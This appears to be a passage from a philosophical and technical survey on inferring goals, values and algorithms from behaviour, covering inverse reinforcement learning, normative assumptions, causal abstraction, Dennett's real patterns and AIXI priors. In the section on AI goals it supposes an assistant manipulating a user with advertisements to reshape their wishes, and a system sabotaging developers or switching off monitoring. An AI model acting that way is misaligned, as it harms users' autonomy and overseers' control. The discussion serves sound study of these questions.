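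An anchor therefore needs a justification from outside the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that economists often use doing nothing, keeping things as they are or taking an outside option as the anchor. Some of these anchors are much safer than others. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial fiction readers in which the anchor is to stop reading. A reader who stops pays nothing more and gets nothing more from the story, so a payoff of zero is reasonable at any point in the plot. Doing nothing is harder to defend as an anchor when its cost changes with the state, as it may when an old engine gets more expensive to keep with every mile. Van der Laan and colleagues allow a looser condition that fixes the average reward of some reference policy in each state, but someone still has to know that average.

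Another approach is to exclude a variable from the reward. Suppose two shoppers face the same price today, but one has reason to expect a sale tomorrow. If the expected sale affects only future payoffs, any difference in what they buy today shows how much they care about the future. This restriction again depends on a claim about the subject matter, and it would fail if, for example, people enjoy buying things less when they know a sale is coming. Rawat and Rust report that Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord used restrictions on rewards to also recover the discount factor, which most studies assume.

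### Beliefs and values

So far, we have assumed that the agent knows how its environment works. If the agent might be wrong, the problem gets harder, because its actions depend on both what it wants and what it expects to happen.

Suppose the machine wants to be in B but believes that its buttons are reversed. It usually presses "stay" in A, expecting to move to B, and "switch" in B, expecting to remain there. It behaves exactly like a machine that wants to be in A and understands its buttons. This reversal resembles the one that Armstrong and Mindermann produce with an unknown planner, but this machine plans well and only its beliefs are wrong.

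Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, which means that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. We can then estimate the beliefs by watching what follows each action. The assumption is plausible when people get quick and repeated feedback. The machine with reversed beliefs, for example, would soon notice that it keeps ending up in A. The assumption is much less plausible for decisions made once or twice in a lifetime, such as choosing a career.

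We can also assume the values and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumes servers want to win the game and restricts the form their beliefs can take. Under these assumptions, a researcher can infer from the directions of their serves how likely they think each serve is to succeed. This works because professionals almost certainly want to win their service games. In both cases, the researcher has to know something about either the beliefs or the values to learn about the other. Watching more choices of the same kind would not help, since the two machines agree on every choice in the two rooms.

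### Errors in the assumed model

No simple model describes people exactly. The standard ones assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, but behavioural research suggests that they are most impatient about short delays and that risk affects their choices. Skalse and Abate ask whether a mostly accurate model leads to a mostly accurate inferred reward, or whether a slight error in the model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For each standard model, they derive the exact conditions under which behaviour can depart from the model without leading to false conclusions about the reward.

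The formula for noisy policies suggests a danger, because it contains the logarithm of a probability, which changes quickly when the probability is small. Suppose the machine presses "switch" in A once in 1,000 steps. If we assume V is zero, we infer that "stay" is better by 6.9. If a sticky button raises the rate to one in 100, we infer that "stay" is better by 4.6. The button has altered fewer than 1 per cent of the machine's choices but changed our estimate by 2.3, which is more than the entire preference of the machine that chose A 80 per cent of the time.

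Other errors are milder. If the reward depends only on the current room and the true discount factor is 0.9, an observer who assumes 0.5 will conclude that the 80 per cent machine values A over B by 2.77 instead of 1.54, but will still identify the favourite room correctly. The worst errors, such as a mistake about the machine's beliefs, would reverse the preference.

Evidence from experiments is limited. Skalse and Abate cite work by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who tried many models from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. They also cite Rachel Freedman and colleagues, who studied observers who were wrong about which options were available and found that the consequences can be catastrophic. For example, if we don't know that a shop has run out of cherries, a customer who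 buys apples seems to prefer them to cherries.

### Agents that are still learning

All of these models assume that the agent already knows how to get what it wants. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. Their example is a service that recommends films to someone who is still finding out which kinds they enjoy, so the viewer's early choices reflect ignorance as well as taste.

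They first assume only that the viewer has no regret in the long run, meaning that the viewer's total shortfall, compared with always choosing the best option, grows more slowly than the number of choices. The service can then do well by simply predicting that the viewer's latest choice is the best one. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the service's total shortfall is at most 1 more than the bound on the viewer's. A similar result holds when there are several states, with the number of states in place of the 1.

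But the service can't learn more than the viewer's favourite genre. A viewer who always chooses thrillers has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and everything else 0, and also has none if all genres are equally good. Any reward the service predicts must be far from at least one of these, and the error doesn't shrink with time. The perfect planner had the same limitation, since "settle in A" showed only that A was at least as good as B.

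Abdel Sadek and colleagues can guarantee more if the viewer keeps choosing noisily. In this second model, the viewer's estimates of how good the options are approach the truth over time. The viewer chooses better-looking options more often, with a known amount of noise. The service takes logarithms of how often the viewer has chosen each option, as in the formula for noisy policies. If the total error in the viewer's estimates grows like the square root of the number of choices, the service's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error tends to zero. The bound gets worse when some options are rare, for the same reason that the sticky button mattered. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that the service can also learn to predict the viewer's eventual pattern of choices at a similar rate.

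They admit that this model isn't realistic about human limitations, because a chooser whose noise fit it perfectly would need precise estimates of every option's value. The model also requires the noise to continue for ever. If a viewer tries every genre and then watches only thrillers, those choices show that thrillers are the favourite but give no reliable evidence about which genre ranks second.

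## The view that the interpreter must supply what the evidence leaves open

Interpreting people's choices requires a model of the decision-maker. Economists who assume that doing nothing is worth zero, or that people's beliefs are accurate, can't learn either from the choices they study. On the view that the interpreter must supply what the evidence leaves open, more evidence would never remove the need for such assumptions. Researchers have reached this conclusion about human values and, for different reasons, about neural networks.

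### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the interpreter must supply what they call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which rewards a person is likely to have, and about what counts as roughly rational, that nobody can deduce from observation alone. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no statement about what is the case implies what ought to be the case.

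In an example from their appendix, Alice and Bob are playing poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if his two hidden cards are the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare hands.

Alice may want to win Bob's money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand, one reward is exactly the negative of the other. Calling makes sense if she wants to win and is going by the odds, but also if she wants to lose and is going by Bob's confidence. So even if we assume that she is rational, we can't tell whether she wants to win or lose.

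Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how she decides. One program might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above a half. Another might estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it is below a half. The first suggests that she wants money, and the second that she wants Bob. But this inference works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" stands for her chance of winning, and variables in a brain have no labels. Armstrong concludes in *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* that even an agent's full algorithm does not determine its reward or how rational it is.

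We could watch Alice play a hand in which she already knows Bob's cards. If she folds when she knows she would win, she probably wants him to have the money. This is a good inference, but it assumes she didn't fold by mistake.

### Agreement about who is irrational

People often agree when they judge someone's wishes and mistakes. The proof that any reward fits any behaviour applies to human observers too, so the behaviour alone can't explain this agreement. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions.

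Armstrong gives an evolutionary explanation in *Is my result wrong*. People use similar mental machinery to interpret others and themselves, so an observer's account of someone's wishes usually resembles that person's own. *Humans interpreting humans* gives the example of a person who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face. Almost everyone would say this person is angry with you. Armstrong turns this agreement into an explicit assumption that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about those preferences and that rationality.

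The argument shows that people share assumptions, but not that all of them are inborn. Children could learn some from the adults around them, which would help explain why Americans and Indians interpret the same behaviour differently. The argument also does not show that the assumptions are false or arbitrary. People are usually right about which of two sticks is longer, even though they agree partly because they have similar eyes.

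One reader of *Is my result wrong* objected that the same proof would show that computers have no files, since one can completely simulate a computer's physics without mentioning files. The reader proposed defining values by assuming that people's actual choices serve their values better than most of the alternatives would. This modest assumption rules out the account in which Ann wants to harm her friends and usually fails. But it is still a normative assumption, so the objection does not refute Armstrong's main claim.

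Such assumptions can enter a system without anyone stating them. Suppose programmers collect examples of clickbait, train a network to detect it and adjust the settings until the results look right. Armstrong points out that they have used their own judgement about what readers click on but don't really want to read. He expects the detector to do worse in unfamiliar situations, where that judgement is less reliable.

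### The principle of charity

Philosophers of language had already faced a problem with two unknowns. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter learning a stranger's language from scratch, a task he called radical interpretation. What the stranger says depends on both what the words mean and what the stranger believes. If the stranger says the same sentence whenever it rains, the sentence may mean that it is raining. It may also mean that the sun is shining, if the stranger is always wrong about the weather.

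Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the stranger is mostly right and mostly consistent. Like assuming a planner, this fixes one unknown so that the interpreter can find the other.

In 1974 David Lewis posed the wider problem of working out what a man called Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean, given all the physical facts about him. Lewis's version of charity attributes to Karl roughly the beliefs and desires that we would have if we had lived his life, so Karl can be wrong where his experience would have misled anyone. A separate principle requires that his beliefs and desires make sense of what he does. Davidson's version of charity is mainly about belief, so Lewis's is closer to what a machine would need in order to learn human values.

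Davidson and Lewis treat charity as part of what it means to have beliefs, not as an assumption about others that could turn out to be wrong. If they are right, the interpreter has less freedom than Armstrong suggests. But a standard based on what we would want in someone's place is hard to apply to an AI system, which has not lived anything like a human life. Armstrong similarly expects empathy to fail for minds very different from ours.

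### Attempts to learn people's biases

If assumptions about the planner are the problem, one could learn the planner from data instead. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with a neural network that turns rewards into actions. Their motivating example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who models the student as a standard noisy planner can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later.

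"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" first assumes that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. This excludes planners that behave arbitrarily from one task to the next, but not a person who consistently pursues the opposite of their reward. The paper therefore adds one of two further assumptions, either that people are close to optimal or that we know what they wanted on some of the tasks.

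They tested these methods on 12 simulated demonstrators, including short-sighted, overconfident and noisy ones, in small grids with rewards on seven squares. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner obtained using the inferred rewards.

| What the method assumed | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator is noisy but unbiased | 79.7% |
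| Same planner on every task, with known rewards on 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| Same planner on every task, close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Same planner on every task, and nothing more | 2.6% |

The method in the last row nevertheless predicted behaviour well. When the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started from a near-optimal planner. Its planner and reward together fitted the behaviour better, but the reward on its own was almost useless. This is strong evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises in practice and that better prediction need not solve it.

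Learning the planner also reduced accuracy. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, about 11 percentage points more than the learned planners. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases, at least with the networks of the time.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, removed that drawback by leaving out the planner. They trained a network on examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards, so that it learned to infer rewards directly from behaviour. It scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' test. In a simulated robot task, the network's input showed an arm reaching towards the place where an object should go, without picking the object up. A robot trained on the inferred reward closed 82 per cent of the distance between the object and its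 goal, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true reward. Robots that imitated the gestures made no progress.

The method could learn even from an arm that reached for the wrong place, as long as the error was systematic, because the training examples revealed it. But someone has to know the correct rewards for those examples. In a simulator, the programmer writes them. For human behaviour, someone would have to say what each person wanted, which is already an interpretation. The method also assumes that people will later behave as they did in the examples.

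Other methods need less information about rewards, but each keeps some assumption about the person.

- *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) estimates how noisy a person is instead of using a default value. This improved the rewards inferred from the comparisons of simulated short-sighted people, but the method still assumes the usual form of noise.
- *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) recovers the same reward from two simulated people who share a goal but have different beliefs about their surroundings. It assumes a rule for how people value a path that stops before the end.
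- *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has people demonstrate a task again while paying attention to features they may have neglected. It assumes that their reward hasn't changed and that they attend to what the robot asked about.
- *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes no particular kind of noise, but requires an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best result. If the limit is high enough, every reward fits.

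A bias can even help an observer who knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person near a dangerous hole moves away from it whatever rewards lie beyond it, while an over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. That choice reveals which reward is larger, but only to an observer who knows the person is over-optimistic.

Armstrong suggests in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* that a machine might need only a short instruction, such as to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. The instruction can be short because the psychologists have already made the normative assumptions. The machine would also have to understand their concepts as people do.

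### Accepting that every network implements every algorithm

For neural networks, Geiger, Harding and Icard's *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts Sutter and colleagues' theorem and declines to restrict the alignment maps. Its argument has five steps.

1. To explain a system by the algorithm it runs is to give a causal explanation. A causal explanation tells us what would have happened if something had been different, and so how to change the result.
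2. Causal abstraction is therefore a suitable definition of implementation.
3. If we allow every invertible recoding of the activations, the theorem applies.
4. These recodings still give us control. For every change to the algorithm, there is a change to the network that has the predicted effect, and we can change one variable while leaving the others alone.
5. Anyone who rejects the stranger recodings therefore needs a reason that has nothing to do with control, such as a theory of which variables are natural.

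They conclude that we should accept the unrestricted definition and look for the missing content in what makes an explanation good.

Geiger and colleagues compare Sutter and colleagues' theorem with results by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970 and by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt in 2024, among others. Roughly, these results show that any agent that succeeds at certain tasks must contain a model of its world. Researchers usually welcome them, although, as Geiger and colleagues point out, they do not limit how we may map the model onto the agent. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we could welcome Sutter and colleagues' theorem too, as a method for controlling a network through any algorithm we like. But if the mapping is unrestricted, saying that an agent contains a model of its world may add little to saying that it succeeds.

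The control in step 4 is also less impressive than it sounds. Anyone who can set a network's activations freely can make it give any answer it is able to give. The map groups these changes under names such as "subtotal", but, as in the restaurant example, we have to know what each change will do before we can construct the map.

Geiger and colleagues give an example in which implementation seems too easy. The task is again hierarchical equality, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs of objects match or neither does. One circuit computes whether the first pair matches, then computes the final answer in a single step from all four objects. No part of it computes whether the second pair matches. We can still define a variable for this, because the second pair matches exactly when the first check and the final answer are both "yes" or both "no". But to change the first check without changing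 this variable, we would have to replace the rule that produces the final answer.

Many people would deny that this circuit really compares the second pair. Geiger and colleagues reply that it does implement an algorithm that compares both pairs, but that the algorithm explains the circuit badly. If we only wanted to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs, they think we would need nothing more. But we usually also want to know how a system will handle new inputs and how further training will change it.

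Suppose a child can do the task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child does it by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, we can predict success with arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. The prediction depends on the child being able to treat arrows as it treated faces. A contrived recoding gives us no reason to expect this, because it need not match how the system sorts its inputs. We would need experiments to find out whether simpler maps predict better.

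The difference between this view and the one that restricts maps is partly verbal. Geiger and colleagues also expect to need limits on the maps, but as conditions for a useful explanation, not as part of the definition of implementation. The right limits may therefore vary with the kind of system and the task. They also allow that the best explanation may not fit perfectly. If a network makes one odd mistake, it strictly implements an algorithm that includes the mistake, but the simpler algorithm without it may be the better explanation.

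### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett had already defended imperfect descriptions of this kind in *Real Patterns* (1991). He considers a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars and a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows some description shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

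Dennett counts beliefs and goals as real if they make behaviour much easier to predict. His example is a chess program built in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. Someone who knew only the rule would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps to find the program's next move. If they knew that the program was trying to win at chess, they could look for a good move instead and would usually predict well.

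This doesn't mean that observers invent goals. Astrologers also find elaborate patterns in events, but Dennett remarks that people have got rich only by selling those patterns, not by betting on them. Whether a description helps us win bets doesn't depend on whether we like it. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett also requires talk of goals to unify episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. He thinks that this would exclude thermostats.

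Dennett nevertheless leaves some choice to the observer, because two real patterns can conflict. Suppose Brown and Jones have different accounts of what Ella believes and wants. Both accounts predict her well, and each treats its failures as noise. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she kills herself, Jones was wrong about something very important, but Jones's account may have done better on other occasions. Dennett argues that there need not be a deeper fact that makes one account the true one.

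Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett considers this comparison too comforting, because switching between interpretations can change what one predicts, while switching between temperature scales never does.

Prediction is also not enough for Armstrong's purposes. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, agrees that ascribing preferences means taking a stance, but he says that Dennett takes it to predict people, while a machine that learns values takes it to find out how to help them. According to Armstrong, an AI system could predict people perfectly and still conclude, without being wrong, that they are fully rational. Dennett's test distinguishes this account from one that includes human mistakes only if one of them makes prediction easier.

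### Whether an AI system's goals depend on who is asking

If the interpreter supplies part of the answer, "this system wants to help its users" could be true on one interpretation and false on another. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly hold that goal-directedness depends on the observer. This seems to be a serious problem for safety claims, because a developer could choose whichever interpretation makes its system look harmless.

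One reply is that an answer can depend on assumptions without depending on anyone's opinion. Once we fix the planner, the possible goals and the permitted maps, the evidence determines which ascriptions fit, and a critic can check the result. Developers would have to state these assumptions before they saw the results, or they could keep changing them until the system passed. Even then, checking the result wouldn't show that the assumptions were good.

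Agreement among experts isn't enough to show that an interpretation is correct. Armstrong notes that people once applied their empathy to the weather and concluded that gods were behind it. "Thor is angry" seems simple to us because we already have the mental machinery for understanding anger, but a full description of that machinery would be far longer than the laws of electromagnetism. People who use the same machinery to interpret an AI system may all make the same mistake.

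Another reply is that many safety claims are predictions. "The system will not switch off its monitoring" can be true or false whatever the system wants. Two accounts of its goals that agree about everything it would ever do are equally good for making such predictions. If they agree only about what it does now, they may differ about the effects of further training. For example, a system that wants to help and succeeds may behave just like one that wants to do harm and fails, but training that corrects the second system's mistakes could make it dangerous. Choosing between the two accounts then depends partly on what training will do, which an experiment could help to establish.

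Ella's case is harder, because safety often depends on rare and extreme situations. Two accounts of an AI system could have equally good records overall but differ on whether it would ever sabotage its developers. Dennett says that someone who looked closely enough at the physical details could predict what Ella does, but that this is usually impractical. Developers can examine an AI system more closely than anyone can examine Ella, because they can read its activations and rerun it in a changed situation. They can therefore settle some of these disagreements, provided they think of the right situation to test.

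Some safety claims, however, go beyond prediction. Suppose an AI assistant shows someone persuasive advertisements until they buy a product. Two accounts fit everything the person did: either they now want the product and are acting rationally, or their wishes never changed and the advertisements led them to act against those wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a machine overrides a person's reward when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour serves that reward badly. By this definition, the assistant overrode the person's reward only on the second account.

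The assistant may also have a reason to prefer the first account, because when it isn't certain what the person wants, it can sometimes raise its own estimate of success by steering the person towards a wish that is easy to satisfy. To defend the assistant, its developer has to say what the person wanted before the advertisements and justify the assumptions behind that answer. Pointing out that the person bought the product willingly isn't enough.

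## Is any restriction more than a choice of ours?

Every restriction depends on something we could have chosen differently. A preference for short descriptions depends on a language, linear maps depend on a system of coordinates, goals about outcomes depend on a list of variables, and inferences from people's choices depend on a planner. If another choice would give a different answer, and nothing favours either choice, the restriction makes the claim arbitrary instead of empty.

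The planner is the most familiar case, since replacing it with its opposite reverses the goal. The choice of variables can have an equally large effect. When the target is the room where the two-room machine ends up, the measure of goal-directedness from MacDermott and colleagues gives the two settling policies the maximum score and the other two zero. If the target is instead whether the machine changes rooms, a utility function can favour moving or not moving, so it predicts "always stay" and "always switch" perfectly, and these two policies get the maximum score. The settling policies now score zero, because each moves from one room but not from the other, and the utility function predicts this no better than chance.

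Whether changing rooms is an outcome or just the action under another name depends on the machine's buttons. If they are labelled "go to A" and "go to B", the room where the machine ends up is the action, and whether it moved is the outcome.

The choice of coordinates matters in the same way. Suppose a network stores a quantity as the product of two positive activations. No linear map of the activations can compute that product. But if we use the logarithms of the activations as coordinates, a linear map can compute the logarithm of the product, because it is the sum of those logarithms.

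A real case is a model trained on games of Othello, in which players place black and white discs on a board. Geiger and colleagues mention an early study that found the model represented the board non-linearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found a linear representation by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one set of labels into the other.

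### The choice of language

The usual answer to worries about language is the invariance theorem. Let K₁(x) and K₂(x) be the lengths of the shortest programs that output x in two languages, each of which can express every program. Then there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c.

To prove this, we write an interpreter for the second language in the first. If we put the interpreter in front of any program in the second language, we get a program in the first, so K₁(x) is at most K₂(x) plus the interpreter's length. The same argument works in the other direction, and neither interpreter depends on x.

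The constant can still be larger than the differences we care about. Suppose that in an ordinary language it takes 500 bits to describe Ann as wanting to help her friends and usually succeeding, and 510 bits to describe her as wanting to harm them and usually failing. If each extra bit halves the probability, the first account is about 1,000 times as probable as the second. We can now invent a language in which the program "0" outputs the second account, and "1" followed by any ordinary program runs that program. The second account then takes 1 bit and the first takes 501, so the second is 2⁵⁰⁰ times as probable. The invariance theorem holds, but its constant is at least 509, because the second account takes 510 bits in the ordinary language and 1 bit in the new one.

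Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that such languages exist, and say that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem. Their condition would exclude this language, because reversing the one-bit account adds 500 bits. But any language that meets their condition gives the two accounts of Ann nearly equal lengths, so we can't use length to judge with much confidence which is right.

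The choice of language does less harm when the aim is to predict a long sequence. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an ideal predictor that gives shorter programs more weight. If some program generates the sequence, the predictor's total number of mistakes is at most a multiple of that program's length. A bad language adds only a fixed number to this limit, which matters less and less as the sequence goes on. In Ann's case, however, both accounts predict exactly the same behaviour, so no amount of data can correct for a bad choice of language.

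### Bad priors for an ideal agent

Leike and Hutter prove that the choice of language can ruin the performance of an agent that has to act, even when it has plenty of data. They study AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Suppose AIXI maximizes reward over only its first m steps. Leike and Hutter construct a language in which every program begins with m extra bits, one for each step. Where a bit is 1, the language reverses the agent's action before the environment responds. All strings of m bits are equally likely, so the environment is equally likely to receive every sequence of actions, whatever AIXI does. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward and is optimal.

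Another construction makes AIXI follow any computable policy we choose. It uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. Leike and Hutter call this "hell" and the resulting prior "dogmatic". They give the punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture of environments a weight of ε/2, for a small ε. With ε at 0.01, AIXI assigns a probability of about 99 per cent to departures leading to hell. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected average reward from departing is at most about 0.0099, so AIXI follows the policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

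AIXI never discovers its mistake, because the two environments give identical observations to an agent that follows the policy. Suppose AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy is correct on only every third bit. AIXI will keep following the policy and average 1/3, although it could average 1/2 by guessing at random. The dogmatic prior is built by copying a policy into the agent's beliefs, much as the indicator reward is built by copying one into its goals.

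These priors also undermine a well-known measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter defined a policy's intelligence as its average reward across all computable environments, weighted by a prior based on program length. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own language, but it scores close to zero in some other language. Every computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some choice of language.

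If we require a language to be easy to translate to and from an ordinary one, someone still has to choose the ordinary language. The requirement also may not exclude the dogmatic prior. With ε at 0.01, that prior comes from a language that needs only seven extra bits to run the ordinary language. Translation the other way requires a description of the policy, but that may be short too if the policy is to do nothing. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing an ordinary language by letting computers simulate one another at random, with shorter translations more likely, and looking for the long-run share of time spent on each, but no stable set of shares exists.

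Vanessa Kosoy's measure of agency partly avoids the problem by including the length of the agent's prior in the penalty for ascribing a goal. A dogmatic prior contains the policy, so using one doesn't raise the policy's score. However, the lengths still depend on the choice of description language.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever its prior. This seemed to be a merit that didn't depend on the language.

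Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Suppose policy σ does at least as well as policy π everywhere, and better somewhere. The two must then take different actions after some history that both could produce. We can construct an environment that first produces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. π does better than σ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action.

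This is another triviality result, and it does not depend on the choice of language. Every policy is Pareto optimal because the list of environments includes one that favors it. The original proof covered deterministic policies, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends it to all policies.

Some results about AIXI are more encouraging. If the agent can always recover from its mistakes and gives enough weight to the distant future, the best policy under any prior eventually does about as well as possible. A bad prior does damage when the agent explores too little, and a version of the agent that explores more overcomes it. AI researchers can likewise correct a bad choice of restriction by running experiments, as long as the rival descriptions imply different results for some experiment.

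### Grue and natural properties

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that even ordinary predictions depend on a choice of concepts. He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before some future time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" predicts that an emerald first examined after t will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts that it will be blue. Saul Kripke gave a similar example for arithmetic. His operation "quus" gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. A network tested only on numbers below 57 could be computing either addition or quus.

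Rejecting "grue" because its definition mentions a time makes the choice of good concepts depend on the language, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* points out. Suppose a language has basic words for "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Its speakers would define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so their definition of "green" would mention a time. Mentioning a time also isn't always a fault. *Projectibility*, in the same encyclopedia, gives the example of events within 30 milliseconds of the big bang, which cosmologists can generalise about.

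The two rooms have the same structure. We can define "the machine moved" as "it started in A and ended in B, or the reverse". But if we start with "moved", we can define "it ended in A" as "it started in A and didn't move, or started in B and did". Neither definition is simpler than the other.

Goodman's solution was to prefer entrenched concepts, the ones that people have already used successfully in predictions. Kahane, in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, argues that this is inadequate. I think the most serious difficulty is that entrenchment depends on how people have spoken rather than on what emeralds are like. People who had always spoken of "grue" would be as justified in continuing to use it as we are with "green". Entrenchment is also little help with a network's activations, because nobody has a long-established vocabulary for them.

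David Lewis held that some properties are objectively more natural than others, whatever anyone's interests or language. According to Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness*, for example, he would have counted being negatively charged as much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. Lewis also had a triviality problem to solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains that if every way of grouping things counts as a property, any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others. Everything is then equally similar to everything else.

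Lewis also applied naturalness to minds. On his account, the beliefs and desires we ascribe to someone should make sense of what the person is disposed to do and should concern fairly natural properties, and the right ones are those that best combine the two. This would count against ascribing a goal such as "help friends until t and harm them afterwards".

Lewis expected physics to identify the most natural properties, and suggested ranking the others by how simply we can define them in terms of those. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* reports, Theodore Sider worried that "green" and "grue" would both need infinitely long definitions, and so would rank equally. The deepest objection comes from Shamik Dasgupta, who asks why anyone should care about naturalness. He invents a rival feature, "graturalness", which grue has to a higher degree than green. If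 a defender says that natural properties make things similar, Dasgupta answers that gratural ones make things "grimilar". The entry notes that this strategy is so general that perhaps it would defeat any claim about what is valuable for its own sake.

Naturalness helps to exclude strange goals, but even if it is real, we can't use it to determine whether Ann wants to help or harm her friends, because the two goals seem equally natural.

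Goodman's problem shows that other inferences need a restriction too, not just ascriptions of goals and algorithms. Swoyer (2003) observes that every kind of inductive inference, from learning a first language to microphysics, requires some way to limit the hypotheses. But we can test the rival hypotheses about emeralds by looking at one after t, while no later observation of Ann's behaviour will decide between the two accounts of her.

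### What could justify a restriction

Even when we could have chosen a different restriction, the physical workings of a system sometimes give us a reason for our choice. In the example with logarithms, the network's next layer multiplies the activations, not their logarithms, by a matrix, so the network's construction favours one system of coordinates. We can also inspect the wiring of the two-room machine. If a single wire sends it to whichever room it isn't in, switching is the action and the room is the outcome. If it has a separate wire for each room, the room is the action and switching is the outcome.

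This is a good reason to prefer linear maps, but it doesn't tell us which ones to allow. Suppose we recode a layer's activations with an invertible matrix M and replace the next layer's matrix W with WM⁻¹. The two changes cancel, so matrix multiplication gives no reason to prefer rotations to maps that also stretch. The rescaling step in a transformer gives some reason, because it depends on the overall size of the activations, which a rotation preserves. Neuroscientists also disagree about which maps to allow. Many look for linear maps because other parts of the brain could easily use information in that form, but some researchers consider these maps too permissive and others too restrictive.

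Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly and uses in its computations. This gives some support to linear maps, though most researchers had searched only with linear maps and would have missed an exception. Since parasite features can pass the tests even with linear maps, the construction of the layers can't fully justify the restriction.

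The process that produced a system can help us choose the list of variables. If developers reward a model when its code passes a set of tests, the test results are a sensible candidate for what it cares about, while the pattern of static on a television is not. Training may also favour some simplicity restriction. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that people and networks both tend to learn compact rules. The relevant language for measuring simplicity is then the one in which the learner's own rules are short, and we don't choose that language. But a compact rule for behaviour may still be consistent with several goals.

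A system can also come to pursue something that merely accompanied the rewarded outcome, as happened in human evolution. Armstrong and Mindermann consider explaining human biases as the best choices that a mind with limited computing power could make in our ancestors' environment. They object that this would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which is certainly false.

Successful predictions can support any of the restrictions. If using linear maps or a particular planner keeps producing correct predictions about new cases, that is evidence that the restriction matches something in the system. But "grue" has the same record of success as "green" until time t, so a good record supports a restriction only for cases like those already tested.

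Human agreement is the best support for assumptions about a person's planner, because people have a lot of experience of one another and the goals in question are theirs. But their judgements are unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of questions can change what people say about their own values.

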